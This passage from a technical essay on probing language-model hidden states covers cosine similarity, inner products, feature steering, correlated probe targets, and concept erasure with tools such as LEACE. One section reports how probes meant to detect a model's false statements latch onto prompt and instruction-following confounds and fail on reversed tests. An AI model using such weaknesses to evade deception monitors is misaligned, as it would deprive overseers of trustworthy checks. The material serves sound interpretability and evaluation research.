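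Rotating one layer changes only the cosines between the layers. After a random rotation, the expected absolute cosine is 0.011, whatever it was before. Randomly rotating layer 30 would therefore be expected to lower the cosine of 0.751 further than residualising did, while every probe and encoding model would perform exactly as before.

He and colleagues use the cosines as evidence about what each residual contains, but rotation changes the cosines without changing that content. The cosines do have some meaning as a description of how the model stores things, because a layer's coordinates are not arbitrary. Layers 20 and 30 belong to the same running sum, and rotating one of them would disrupt the later layers unless their weights were rotated to match.

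He et al. do not report a random or mismatched baseline for the cosines, cosines for centred raw states, or a test with a rotated layer. Centring or rotation could not have lowered the accuracy of the retrained probes, so their drops in accuracy are much stronger evidence than the cosines.

### Linear information that cosines miss

A probe can read a label that barely affects cosine similarity, because it can give all its weight to one direction, while a cosine weights every direction in proportion to how much the vectors vary along it. Suppose a state has 400 coordinates, where the first is a label of +1 or −1 and the rest are random noise with variance 1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate is always right. The squared length of a state is about 400, so sharing a label raises the cosine of two states by only 1/400, or 0.0025, and having different labels lowers it by as much. The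 noise makes cosines vary by about 0.05, twenty times more, so they are nearly useless for finding out which states share a label.

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Each model played all 30 over a total of 600 conversations, each 15 turns long. The researchers tried to identify the persona from the hidden state just before the model replied.

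Sun and colleagues' methods included a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a state according to the ten labelled states with the highest cosine similarity to it. They also computed cosines after reducing the states to ten dimensions, chosen either from the probe's weights or as the directions with the most variance. The scores are AUCs, for which chance is 0.5.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
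|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, full state | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions of most variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Using the ten dimensions from the probe closed about 60 to 70% of the gap between the full-state cosine and the probe, but using the ten with the most variance made the cosine slightly worse. The persona information was therefore concentrated in directions that contribute little to a state's total variation. Centring the states did not close the gap, so the shared average was not the only cause.

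The training and test conversations used the same personas and topics, so the probe may have partly relied on wording peculiar to a persona. Even if it did, the cosines largely missed what the probe detected. The gap was much smaller when the task was to judge the sentiment of single sentences, where the probe outperformed the cosines by 0.03 to 0.09. Cosines can therefore work well enough for some properties, but one has to run the probe to find out which.

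Sun and colleagues' classifiers compared states of different conversations at the same layer, and He and colleagues compared different residuals of the same token, but both comparisons have the same weakness. If the meaning residual and the reasoning residual both encode whether a sentence is true, each in a low-variance direction, their cosine can stay close to zero. The reasoning residual scores above chance on the meaning task, which is evidence that some such information remains.

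### The choice of inner product

The dot product is only one way to define angles. Any symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues defines an inner product, and with it a different cosine:

$$\langle u,v\rangle_M = u^\top M v, \qquad \cos_M(u,v) = \frac{\langle u,v\rangle_M}{\sqrt{\langle u,u\rangle_M\,\langle v,v\rangle_M}}$$

The ordinary cosine is the case in which $M$ is the identity matrix. One choice of $M$ makes "perpendicular" and "uncorrelated across tokens" mean the same thing. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states $h$, and two probes have weights $p$ and $q$, the covariance of their outputs is

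$$\mathrm{cov}(p\cdot h,\ q\cdot h) = p^\top \Sigma\, q$$

With $M = \Sigma$, the cosine of the two weight vectors therefore equals the correlation between the probes' outputs. The ordinary cosine is guaranteed to equal this correlation only if the states vary equally in all directions, and hidden states are far from doing so.

For the directions along which a model stores features, the corresponding choice is $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. It is equivalent to whitening, which means transforming the states so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In the earlier example of tilted directions, the model stored two uncorrelated labels along $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6. In that case

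$$\Sigma = uu^\top + vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v = 0$$

After whitening, the two directions are perpendicular, but the model stores the same information as before. A linear probe predicts the labels equally well from either version of the states.

Training does not determine which inner product is right. A language model scores each next token by the dot product of its final hidden state and that token's unembedding vector. If we multiply all the final states by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the unembeddings by the inverse of its transpose, every score stays the same, but the cosines among the states can change. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if two concepts have perpendicular directions in only one of them.

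There may still be some reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction, in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. They argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, can lead a model to represent independent concepts in almost perpendicular directions, even though the training objective does not require it. This would explain why ordinary cosines are often informative. But it does not show that nearly perpendicular directions represent independent concepts, because directions in a high-dimensional space can be nearly perpendicular for many other reasons.

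A dispute about Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates, shows how easily whitening can mislead. Earlier researchers proposed an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and implemented it by whitening the unembeddings. They found the right angles they had predicted in hierarchies of concepts. For instance, the vector for *animal* was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *animal*.

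In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have shown this pattern. They found similar right angles for five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred random objects, and for the opposite emotions joy and sadness. The pattern even appeared when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones.

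They explain this with a small example. Suppose that whitening has turned the vectors of six tokens, *a* to *f*, into perpendicular vectors of length 1. Invent a category "blegg" that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only *a*. If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0$$

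The made-up hierarchy satisfies the predicted relation exactly, whatever the tokens mean. The post adds the members' vectors, which breaks this relation, but averaging them repairs the argument. Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.022, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot.

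The result for joy and sadness is the least convincing of the three. Both words name emotions and occur in similar sentences, so it is not obvious what the angle between them should be, although Golechha and colleagues expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The random unembeddings are much stronger evidence, because nothing the model learned can explain right angles there.

Gangloff provides a test in which the true relations are known, since mathematical definitions determine which concepts include which. Every abelian group is a group, so the two concepts could hardly be less independent. Using vectors from whitened states, Gangloff computed the cosine between a general concept and the difference between a more specific concept and the general one. The result was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 when the two concepts were unrelated. For vectors of equal length whose own cosine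 is $\rho$, this quantity is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

so $\rho$ is about 0.08 to 0.10 for a concept and the one that directly includes it, and about 0.02 for unrelated concepts. By this measure, all of them are nearly perpendicular.

The overlap shows up without whitening, where texts about a specific concept scored 72 to 85% as high on the general concept's vector as the general concept's own texts did. The two analyses also estimate the vectors differently, so whitening may not be the only reason their results differ. But a reader who saw only the whitened angles could easily conclude that the model represents *group* and *abelian group* as unrelated.

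### Do separate features act separately?

Calling features disentangled often implies that one can be changed without affecting the others. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing a hidden state along a chosen direction and observing what the model then does. Measuring angles or probe scores does not test it.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. Because they generated the text, they could make the concepts uncorrelated or correlate two of them as strongly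 as they liked.

They ran the sentences through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder converts a state into a longer list of numbers, called features, and reconstructs the state from them. Training pushes most features to zero for any given text, in the hope that each one will stand for a single concept.

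By the usual measures, the features were well separated. Most helped predict only one of the four concepts, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the full set of features. The one weakness was that each concept was spread over many features, and probes needed about ten of them to approach their best performance. Linear probes trained directly on the hidden states also looked selective, since each was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the other three.

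Mueller and colleagues then steered the model using individual features. For each value of a concept, such as *science* or *past tense*, they took the feature that correlated most strongly with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much this changed the log-odds of every concept value. If the features acted separately, steering *science* would change the probabilities of the four domains but not those of voice, tense or sentiment.

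Steering usually raised the intended value, but it also changed many others. A feature's selectivity is its effect on its own value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. A value's independence is the effect of its own feature divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on it. Both ratios would be very large if the features acted separately. The averages below are for training data in which two of the concept values had a weak correlation of 0.1.

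| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Pythia-70M: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, depending on the concept, so the average side effect would be about half as large as the intended one, which is still far from selective. A few features did much better than average. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 left the overall pattern much the same. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by correlation, made steering stronger but slightly less selective.

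In a final experiment, Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interact by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. They conclude that the features occupy separate subspaces, and that this separation does not make a feature selective.

The second half of that conclusion is right, but additive effects are not good evidence of separate subspaces. Suppose that a probe reads a concept along the direction $r$, and that steering adds $\alpha u$ and $\beta v$ to the state. The reading changes by

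$$r\cdot(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,(r\cdot u) + \beta\,(r\cdot v)$$

The effects add up whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$, even if they are identical. An $R^2$ near 1 therefore shows mainly that the path from the steered state to the probe is close to linear. This is expected for the sparse shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the probes' input. If they also steered at that layer, no layers came between the steering and the probes, so the additivity follows from algebra.

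When steering and reading happen at the same layer, a side effect arises because the direction that writes one concept is not perpendicular to the direction that reads another ($r\cdot u \neq 0$). When steering happens at an earlier layer, the layers in between can add more side effects. Research from 2025 also found that perpendicular directions can influence each other through later layers.

Two features with a cosine similarity of zero at one layer can still interact at the next. Suppose the state is $(a,b)$ and the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first, giving $(a+b,\ b)$. At the first layer, a change in $b$ does not affect a reading of $a$. After the next layer, the same change shifts the first coordinate by the same amount. The cosine similarity at the first layer cannot capture this effect, because the effect depends on the next layer's weights.

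Mueller and colleagues did not report the cosines between their features, so their experiment does not directly test whether perpendicular features act separately. It also covered only four simple concepts, artificial sentences and two small models. It does show that high scores on measures of what features encode are not enough to predict the effects of changing those features.

He et al. did not steer their model. To do so, one could take the average difference between the reasoning residuals of true and false sentences, add it to the states at layer 30, and measure how the model's answers change on tests of reasoning, factual knowledge and grammar. Large changes in its answers on the grammar tests would count against the claim that the residual isolates reasoning.

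If nothing changed, the test would be inconclusive, because a model can represent something that a particular steering vector fails to control. Gangloff found that adding the vector of a mathematical concept had little effect on what a model wrote. A second model, acting as judge, detected a single inserted sentence about the concept but not the effect of steering. Yet a linear probe on the same models' hidden states distinguished true from false statements that an object belongs to a given structure, with an AUC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one.

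### What a small cosine supports

The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. It is 0.2% for a cosine of 0.045 and 56% for a cosine of 0.751. If layers 21 to 30 had passed the meaning residual on in the same coordinates, and the regression had failed to remove it, the reasoning residual would point largely in the same direction. The small cosines are evidence against that. This is informative because the residual stream copies in the same coordinates by default.

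A small cosine also limits how much adding one vector to a hidden state changes that state's dot product with the other vector at the same layer. Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ changes the dot product with a unit vector by $\alpha$ times the cosine between them. Whether that change is negligible depends on $\alpha$ and on how sensitive the model is to it.

Gangloff measured the cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine averaged 0.09 for emotions and 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. These all look close to zero, and random directions in that model typically reach about 0.014. Gangloff then added an emotion's vector to the model's states and ranked all tokens by how much their probability rose. The emotion's name typically ranked between 20th and 40th,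 while most mathematical names ranked thousands of places lower. In a space with this many dimensions, a cosine of 0.09 can be enough to affect which word the model writes next.

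## What goes wrong when probe targets are correlated?

The toy examples so far specified the directions along which a model stores properties. In a trained model, researchers have to estimate these directions from labelled text. If two labels are correlated, the estimated directions can overlap even when the model stores the properties along perpendicular ones. Removing the overlap can then make a property look absent even though the model stores it in full.

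### Two labels, two perpendicular directions

Suppose that a model stores properties $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, both of length 1:

$$x = a\,u + b\,v$$

Each label has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. One way to estimate the direction for $a$ is to compute the covariance of each coordinate of the state with the label. For a label with two values, the result points the same way as the difference between the average states of the two groups, an estimate known as difference-in-means. Since $a$ has a covariance of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with $b$,

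$$\mathrm{cov}(x,a) = u + \rho v, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(x,b) = \rho u + v$$

The dot product of these two vectors is $2\rho$ and each has a squared length of $1+\rho^2$, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ this cosine is 0.8, although the model's own directions have a cosine of 0. A correlation of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.2, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.99. More data does not help, because tokens with a high $a$ really do have a higher $b$ on average.

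A least-squares probe corrects for this by multiplying the covariances by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. In coordinates along $u$ and $v$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \rho\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The probe for $a$ therefore recovers $u$ exactly, unless the correlation is 1 or −1. But hidden states also contain a great deal that is unrelated to either label. If we represent this as independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the diagonal entries of the matrix become $1+\sigma^2$, and the probe's weights on $u$ and $v$ are proportional to

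$$1+\sigma^2-\rho^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, these are 1.75 and 0.5. The probe for $b$ has the same weights in reverse, so the two probes have a cosine of 0.53. Using $b$ makes the probe for $a$ more accurate, because the noise hides part of $a$ and $b$ helps to predict it. But the probe's output also changes when only $b$ changes, by two sevenths as much as when only $a$ changes by the same amount.

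As the noise grows, the weights approach $1$ and $\rho$, which again gives the difference-in-means direction. A ridge penalty has the same effect because it adds $\alpha/n$ to the diagonal, where $n$ is the number of tokens. When the noise is low, the mixing is slight. With a noise variance of 0.1 and the same correlation, the weight on $v$ is 6% of the weight on $u$. This may be why Mueller and colleagues' probes for simple concepts in generated sentences were robust to label correlations of up to about 0.5.

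### Reading a property and locating it

The noise in this example is independent across coordinates. When coordinates share noise, the trained probe can be more misleading than the difference-in-means. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size although the second contains none of the signal. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The difference-in-means is correctly zero in the uninformative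 channel.

A probe's weights thus specify how to read a property, while the difference-in-means describes how the states of the two groups differ. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) draw a similar distinction between the direction that best separates two groups and the direction along which a state must move to change the property. These directions can differ even when the property is uncorrelated with all others, although Schouten and Bloem suggest that they then coincide. In the earlier example of tilted directions, the labels were uncorrelated, yet the probe had to read along (1, −0.75) a property that the model stored along (1, 0). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* attributes some confusion about sparse autoencoders to the same distinction. Their encoder weights read a feature and their decoder weights write it, and researchers have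 disagreed about which are the "true" feature vectors.

In practice, difference-in-means gives a more stable estimate than a trained probe's weight vector. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Their weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the differences in means had a median of 0.99. A stable estimate can still be wrong, because when the labels are correlated, each fifth of the data gives roughly $u+\rho v$.

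A probe can also rely on the wrong property even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression trained without a regularisation penalty approaches the same solution as training continues.

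Four tokens can show the effect. Two tokens with the label +1 have the states (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with the label −1 have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates the labels perfectly, and the nearest tokens are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also separates them perfectly, but its nearest tokens are at a distance of 1.41, so a max-margin classifier selects it. The second coordinate is uncorrelated with the label over the four tokens. It receives weight only because its sign matches the label on the two tokens closest to the first probe's boundary.

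### Removing one label can hide the other

The obvious response to a mixed probe is to remove $b$. Subtracting what $b$ predicts of $a$ leaves $a - \rho b$, which has a variance of

$$1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1-\rho^2$$

At a correlation of 0.5 this keeps 75% of the variance of $a$, but at 0.9 it keeps only 19%.

Noise makes the effect on a probe's score worse. Suppose the model stores only $a$, with a noise variance of 1, so that a probe explains half the variance of the label. If $b$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $a$, regressing the state on $b$ leaves $a - 0.9b$ plus all of the noise, and a probe on this residual explains only 3% of the variance of $a$. A researcher could easily but wrongly conclude that the model never encoded $a$ and that the original probe was detecting $b$. A weak score on a residual is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't encode the target if the removed property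 is strongly correlated with it.

Kumar and colleagues observed the loss in practice when they tested a method that repeatedly trains a probe for an unwanted concept and deletes the direction it finds. On three text datasets and a synthetic one, the method removed more of what a classifier needed for its main task as the correlation between task and concept increased, until the classifier was only guessing at the highest correlations.

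Residualising can also remove too little of $b$ if the labels for $b$ are inaccurate. Suppose the state contains only $b$, and half the variance of the recorded label is measurement error. Regressing the state on this label leaves half the variance of $b$. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, a probe on the residual still explains about 40% of the variance of $a$, even though the model did not store $a$ separately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem in the social sciences and found that false positive rates were highest, in some cases near 100%, when samples were large and measurements moderately reliable. A probing study with thousands of tokens and labels from an automatic parser or human ratings may meet both conditions.

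### Two kinds of guardedness that exclude each other

Even a perfect removal has a cost when the labels are correlated. Let $a$ and $b$ each be +1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let the state hold only $a$. Regressing it on $b$ leaves $a-0.5b$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Share of tokens | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −0.5 |

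The residual averages zero for both values of $b$, so no linear predictor of $b$ beats a constant guess. But among tokens with $a=+1$, the residual is 0.5 when $b$ is +1 and 1.5 when $b$ is −1, so a linear probe within that group identifies $b$ perfectly, even though the original state contained no information about $b$ beyond what $a$ implies. The regression also moved the two most common combinations closer together, from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, which makes $a$ harder to read for most tokens.

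Haijun He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that such a conflict is unavoidable. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who studied reasoning.) They distinguish the linear guardedness defined earlier, which applies to the whole population, from a task-conditional version that must hold separately within each value of another label. Let $W$ be the label to keep and $Z$ the label to remove, both binary (0 or 1). Let $\pi_1$ be the share of cases with $W=1$ among those with $Z=1$, and $\pi_0$ the share among those with $Z=0$. The difference $\beta = \pi_1-\pi_0$ measures the association between the labels.

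Assume that the state satisfies the task-conditional version. Its average then depends only on $W$, and we can write it as $m_1$ for $W=1$ and $m_0$ for $W=0$. The average for each value $z$ of $Z$ is a weighted mix of the two:

$$\bar x_z = (1-\pi_z)\,m_0 + \pi_z\,m_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar x_1 - \bar x_0 = \beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. So either $\beta$ is zero and the labels are unassociated, or $m_1$ equals $m_0$ and no linear predictor can recover $W$.

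The same holds for residuals of hidden states. If a residual no longer linearly predicts a two-valued syntactic property that is associated with a property of meaning, it must have either lost its linear information about the meaning property or kept some about the syntactic one among words with the same meaning label. The right version of guardedness depends on the question. The task-conditional version is right for testing whether the state contains anything about $Z$ beyond what $W$ already implies.

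### The conflict in images

Haijun He and colleagues tested the consequences on images rather than text. They compared four image models on 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. For each pair, they removed one attribute with the erasure method LEACE, then tried to recover it from images that all had the same value for the other attribute.

On the data used for fitting, a linear probe for the removed attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, as the theory guarantees. Within groups of new images, the better of a linear and a neural-network probe reached an average of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model. Most of this is because LEACE offers no protection against nonlinear probes, not because the two kinds of guardedness conflict. A neural network could recover the attribute almost as well without the group labels. The relevant measure of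 the conflict is therefore how well a linear probe does. For CLIP, one of the image models, a linear probe that also received the other attribute scored 0.58 on average and 0.62 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

The second test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The label to keep was a collapsed lung, and the label to remove was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The two labels were strongly associated, with $\beta$ about 0.77. Haijun He and colleagues compared LEACE with a variant that removes only the differences within each diagnosis. The table shows AUCs for an image model trained on radiographs.

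| Probe | Original | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, better of the two | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUC for the diagnosis by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for the variant, yet it made the tube hardly any harder to detect among cases with the same diagnosis. After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube were harder to detect than those without one. This matches the toy example, where the common combinations moved closer together.

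The 0.606 score could be partly due to fitting LEACE on different images from the ones tested. When Haijun He and colleagues fitted it on the test images, a linear probe still scored 0.564 within one diagnosis group and 0.530 within the other, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for the variant. The remaining effect is small but in the predicted direction. On the face images, the variant's benefit was clear only for the most strongly associated pairs, and over all 85 pairs it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

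### Crossed designs

The simplest remedy is to prevent the correlation with a crossed design, in which every value of one label occurs equally often with every value of the other. Then $\rho$ is zero and the difference-in-means for $a$ is exactly $u$. This is easy to arrange with generated sentences, but with natural text researchers often have to discard examples until the labels balance, which can introduce bias. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) tested this by predicting gender from brain scans, where brain size is the confound. Discarding scans to balance brain size made the classifier look too accurate, because it tended to remove the cases that were hard to classify. Regressing out brain size had the opposite bias and could push accuracy below chance, unless the regression was refitted in each round of cross-validation.

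Pairs of sentences that differ in only one property serve the same purpose as a crossed design. If only $a$ changes from −1 to +1, the two hidden states differ by exactly $2u$, however strongly $a$ and $b$ are correlated in the rest of the text. But it is difficult to change only one property. Adding *not* to "Grass is green" makes a true sentence false, but it also makes an affirmative sentence negative. To separate truth from negation, a dataset also needs false statements, whose negations are true.

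A crossed design removes only the correlations it covers. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, wanted a probe that detects whether a model's answer is correct without relying on cues such as answer length. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word was right. Correct and wrong answers occurred equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone predicted the target.

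Bhandari and colleagues trained neural-network probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of the six tests. For Gemma-2-2b, for example, the AUC on one of the test sets rose from 0.654 to 0.745. On the original questions, the conventional probes did better in two of the three models, as one would expect if they relied on cues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe were also applied to different tokens, and they acknowledge that the balancing may not fully explain the results.

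The claim that the probe can beat chance only by using the model's representation of correctness is too strong. Suppose that 70% of long answers are correct and 70% of short ones are wrong. A probe that counts "True" as right after long answers and "False" as right after short ones will be accurate 70% of the time. A neural network can learn to combine answer length with the words "True" and "False" in this way. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to balance answer length between correct and wrong answers.

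### Reversing the correlation, scoring within groups

When the training data cannot be balanced, the test data may still reveal what a probe relies on. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.8, a probe that reads only $b$ predicts $a$ correctly for 90% of tokens. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a crossed test set and to 10% on a set where the correlation is −0.8. A score well below chance is particularly informative because it means that the probe has learned something systematic other than the intended property.

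von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used such reversals on linear probes that are supposed to detect when a language model states something false. In most training data for these probes, a true answer also follows the user's instructions. The researchers therefore wrote questions for which the true answer breaks an instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. One probe had an AUC of 0.899 on true and false answers given by Llama 3.3 70B in different roles, but 0.105 on this test. All the earlier probes but one scored below 0.5, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests.

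Part of the 0.899 may reflect a correlation between truth and the prompt. Every true answer in that dataset followed a prompt to be a helpful assistant, and every false one followed a prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the scores of two other probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and from 0.901 to 0.328, while the score of 0.899 fell only to 0.885.

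von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, and added questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. This probe had an AUC of 1.000 on the reversed test and 0.976 with the shared character prompt. The first result is unsurprising because the training data targeted that very confound, but the second shows that the improvement carried over to different material.

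Reversed tests can find only the confounds that someone has thought of. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed all three reversed tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a way to look for unknown confounds by collecting a probe's false positives and training a second probe to detect what they have in common. If the two probes point in similar directions, the first one probably relies on the shared feature instead of the concept.

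Another option is to leave the data unchanged and score the probe separately within each value of the correlated label. A probe that uses only $b$ gives all tokens with the same $b$ the same output, so its AUC for $a$ within each group is 0.5, even if it classifies 90% of all tokens correctly. Haijun He and colleagues average the AUCs of the groups, weighting each group by its number of positive–negative pairs.

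The radiographs show that an overall score can miss information the state adds to the diagnosis. After LEACE, the best probe for the chest tube had an overall AUC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but the AUC within the diagnosis groups was 0.771. Averages can still hide differences between groups, and rare combinations make the estimates noisy. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

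### Residualising the target

One can also subtract the correlated property from the label and leave the hidden state alone. For a state $x = au+bv$, the covariance with the residual label is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,\ a-\rho b) = (u+\rho v) - \rho\,(\rho u+v) = (1-\rho^2)\,u$$

This vector points exactly along $u$, whatever the correlation, and would do so even if $u$ and $v$ were not perpendicular. It shrinks as the correlation grows, so estimating it takes more data. The estimate also requires an accurate label for every correlated property.

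In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols, into vectors of 256 numbers, and used linear probes to predict chemical properties from the vectors. Larger molecules have longer strings, so a probe for size could be detecting only length. The researchers predicted each property from the string's length, its numbers of branch and ring symbols and the variety of its symbols. They then trained new probes on the part of each property that this prediction missed.

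The $R^2$ for the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) fell from 0.975 to 0.655. The $R^2$ for the proportion of carbon atoms with only single bonds, which depends less on length, fell from 0.895 to 0.831. Elabid and colleagues class the first property as confounded and the second as chemically meaningful.

The larger fall does not show that the first probe relied on string length, because $R^2$ measures errors relative to the variance of the target, and residualising shrinks that variance. The number of heavy atoms has a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length. If the ordinary correlation is similar, removing what length predicts leaves about 5% of the variance. The original probe's errors amount to 2.5% of the original variance, about half of what remains, so equally large errors would now give an $R^2$ of about 0.5. The actual score of 0.655 is higher, so the vectors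 must contain a good deal of information about the number of atoms beyond what string length provides.

A further experiment by Elabid and colleagues supports this reading. They moved the vectors along each probe's direction and converted them back into molecules. Moving along the heavy-atom direction steadily changed the number of heavy atoms, even though this was one of the most confounded properties. The correlation in the labels was therefore a poor guide to whether moving along the direction would change the property.

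### When one target presupposes another

Balancing is impossible when one label can occur only with another. A word can be in the past tense only if it is a verb, so no amount of data will supply past-tense nouns. If a share $p$ of words are past-tense verbs and a larger share $q$ are verbs of any kind, the correlation between the two labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

If half the words are verbs and half of those are in the past tense, the correlation between the labels "verb" and "past-tense verb" is 0.58. Making past-tense verbs rarer lowers the correlation but never brings it to zero. A probe trained to pick out past-tense verbs from all other words can therefore do fairly well by recognising verbs. The only useful comparison is between past-tense verbs and other verbs, because both groups have the label "verb". The radiographs have a similar overlap, since 1,253 of the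 1,423 images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung.

One task can depend on another even if their labels are uncorrelated. Bhandari and colleagues probe for whether an appended "True" or "False" is right. This label is uncorrelated with whether the answer is correct, but determining it requires some information about the answer's correctness. In the study of Qwen2.5-14B, the reasoning sentences about wugs likewise depend on facts from the meaning sentences, such as that robins fly.

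This makes both low and high scores on the harder task difficult to interpret. A probe may fail because the model cannot draw the inference or because it lacks the fact. A probe may also succeed on the residual after the fact has been removed, if the model has already stored the conclusion in a form that the earlier layer does not linearly predict. A partial remedy is to score the harder task only on items whose prerequisite the model gets right. For the wug sentences, that would mean keeping only the animal pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement about the familiar animals. Missing facts could then no longer explain failures, but a success could still come from a general signal of truth.

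## Does the order of removal decide which feature gets the credit?

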